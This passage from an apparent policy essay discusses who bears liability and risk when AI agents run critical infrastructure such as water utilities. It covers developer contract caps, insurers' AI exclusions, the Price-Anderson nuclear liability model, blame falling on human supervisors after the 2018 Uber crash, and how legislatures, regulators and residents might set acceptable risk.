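Legal liability has to fall on the organisations instead, and contracts often shift it towards the one least able to pay. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other big model developers offer similar terms. They promise to cover customers against copyright claims but not claims for injury or death. If the water utility paid $30,000 a year for an agent on those terms, it could recover at most $30,000 from the developer after an outbreak that cost the town $10 million.

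People who fell ill could sue the utility, but many US states cap the damages public bodies pay. In Britain, a claimant usually has to prove negligence, because the law mostly does not treat AI as a product, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care with an agent. The European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, but a revised directive on defective products, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. Under it, an injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but will not have to prove negligence. Showing this could be difficult if the agent's logs are poor.

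### Insurers back away

Insurance normally spreads such losses, but many insurers are seeking to exclude AI from their coverage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurer W.R. Berkley had proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. In July the company that writes the standard forms confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for agents.

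An insurer that files for an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to apply the one it filed. An October 2025 analysis found that ordinary liability policies still covered injury and property damage from faulty AI, the cover a water utility needs most.

An insurance exclusion for generative AI might not affect a dosing agent that uses reinforcement learning, but Berkley's would. Under Berkley's wording, the utility could lose its cover if someone merely alleged that the agent was involved. People suspected the FAA's SMART system within hours of November's ground stop, so such an allegation is easy to imagine even when the AI did nothing wrong.

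Insurers are understandably cautious because they cannot see how their customers use AI, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Specialist policies exist, but they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyber attacks. CSIS is more pessimistic and wants independent bodies to certify AI systems so that insurers can price their risks. Fathom, the non-profit that developed that idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

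Even a healthy insurance market might not make agents safer. CSIS hopes insurers will demand good practice in return for cover, as fire insurers did with building codes. But it also cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's finding that cyber insurers competed on price and rarely checked their customers' security properly. An employee of a specialist AI insurer, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, says outside checks on AI might become "box-ticking exercises".

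Insurance is also of limited help here, because an insurer prices only what its customer may have to pay. For the power company that is £50 million, so even a perfectly accurate premium would leave out most of the £2 billion.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have dealt before with a technology that private insurers would not fully cover. For nuclear power stations, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total liability for one accident to $560 million, with $60 million from private insurers and the rest from the government. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Act, most recently until 2065, and has changed who pays. Each operator now buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Compensation beyond that depends on Congress.

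Victims get a large, guaranteed fund and do not have to prove negligence after a serious accident. In return, they lose the right to sue for more than the cap. The legislature has in effect accepted, on their behalf, the risk that damage will exceed the cap. Critics call this a subsidy, since the operators would otherwise have to pay for that risk or do without the plant. Supporters reply that a bankrupt operator would pay victims less than the fund does.

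A cap on liability can also bring back the gap between private and public cost. If the law limited the power company's liability to £500 million, the company's expected cost would be £1 million a year. The company would still take the £2 million saving, and the public would still lose.

CSIS argues that the nuclear model generally fits AI poorly because there are only about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, while businesses use AI models in millions of places. That objection is weaker for critical infrastructure, where plants are also at known sites and many already need licences. Pooling the losses is a bigger problem. Reactor owners can pay for one another's accidents because they are unlikely to happen together, but if one flawed agent failed at 1,000 utilities, the utilities that were supposed to pay into the pool would all be claiming from it.

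### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, blame can fall on the human supervisor who was nearest, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and did too little to keep its safety drivers alert. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

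The driver could have braked and was partly to blame. But Uber chose the software and the braking settings, and it had the driver watch a car drive itself for hours, which people do badly.

The water utility's night operator is in a similar position. If the agent asks to lower the chlorine dose during a busy night and the operator approves, the log records the operator's name, but not who decided to have one person on duty or how many requests the agent sent that night. Whoever made those choices should sign for them. The operator should be accountable for an approval only if they had enough time and information to refuse it.

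British law will take this approach with cars. Once the Automated Vehicles Act is fully in force, a person in the driving seat will generally not be criminally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. The company behind the car will answer to the regulator. No similar rule protects people who supervise agents in water plants or control rooms.

### Who should decide

The operator knows the plant best, and HSE starts from the principle that whoever creates a risk should control it. But an operator keeps the savings from deploying an agent and bears only part of any loss, and it cannot see what other plants are running, so it should not be the only judge of how much risk is acceptable.

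A regulator can see many plants at once, so it can refuse to let a whole region depend on one model. It can also demand better evidence when the operator has no financial reason to gather it. But regulators are biased toward delay, because they tend to get blamed for an agent that fails and not for one they delayed, even if the delay led to deaths. They also need staff who understand agents, which small agencies may not have.

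Setting the limit is a political decision. HSE's figure for accidents that kill 50 people came from the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Engineers estimated the danger to people living nearby, Parliament discussed reports on it, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements were made. Legislatures are too slow to rule on each permission, but only they have a good claim to set a cap on liability or a national limit on risk, because these take away people's protection or their money.

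The people exposed to the risk have the strongest claim to be heard, but they have the least practical way to decide, because a town has one water supply and one resident cannot accept the agent while a neighbour refuses it. People also struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million, and even scientists can go wrong with such numbers, according to *Risk within Reason*. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the obstacles to using formal methods to settle public controversies over risk. But residents don't need to be good at probability to say whether a saving on chemicals is worth any extra risk to them, or whether it is fair for one street to bear that risk.

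HSE accepts that society can refuse a risk that experts think is under control, because people doubt that operators will follow the rules or because they do not want the risk at all. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* advises decision makers to take explicit steps to involve the public alongside the technical analysis. This does not give the public a right to decide, but it would reveal objections before the agent starts work.

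A legislature can set the limits on risk and decide who pays, a regulator can decide which kinds of permission meet those limits, and a named person at the plant can accept the remaining risk for a fixed period, after hearing from the people affected. Most American water utilities have no such limits or approvals for agents yet, so the manager decides how much risk to accept.

The manager could reasonably accept the risk of letting the agent raise the chlorine dose in a storm, provided the operators keep watching the river themselves, because the people who bear that risk also benefit. If the agent lowered the dose to save money, the whole town would share a small saving, but the people on the farthest street would bear most of the risk. The manager should therefore take that decision to the town council in a public meeting, with the expected saving and the possible harm written side by side.
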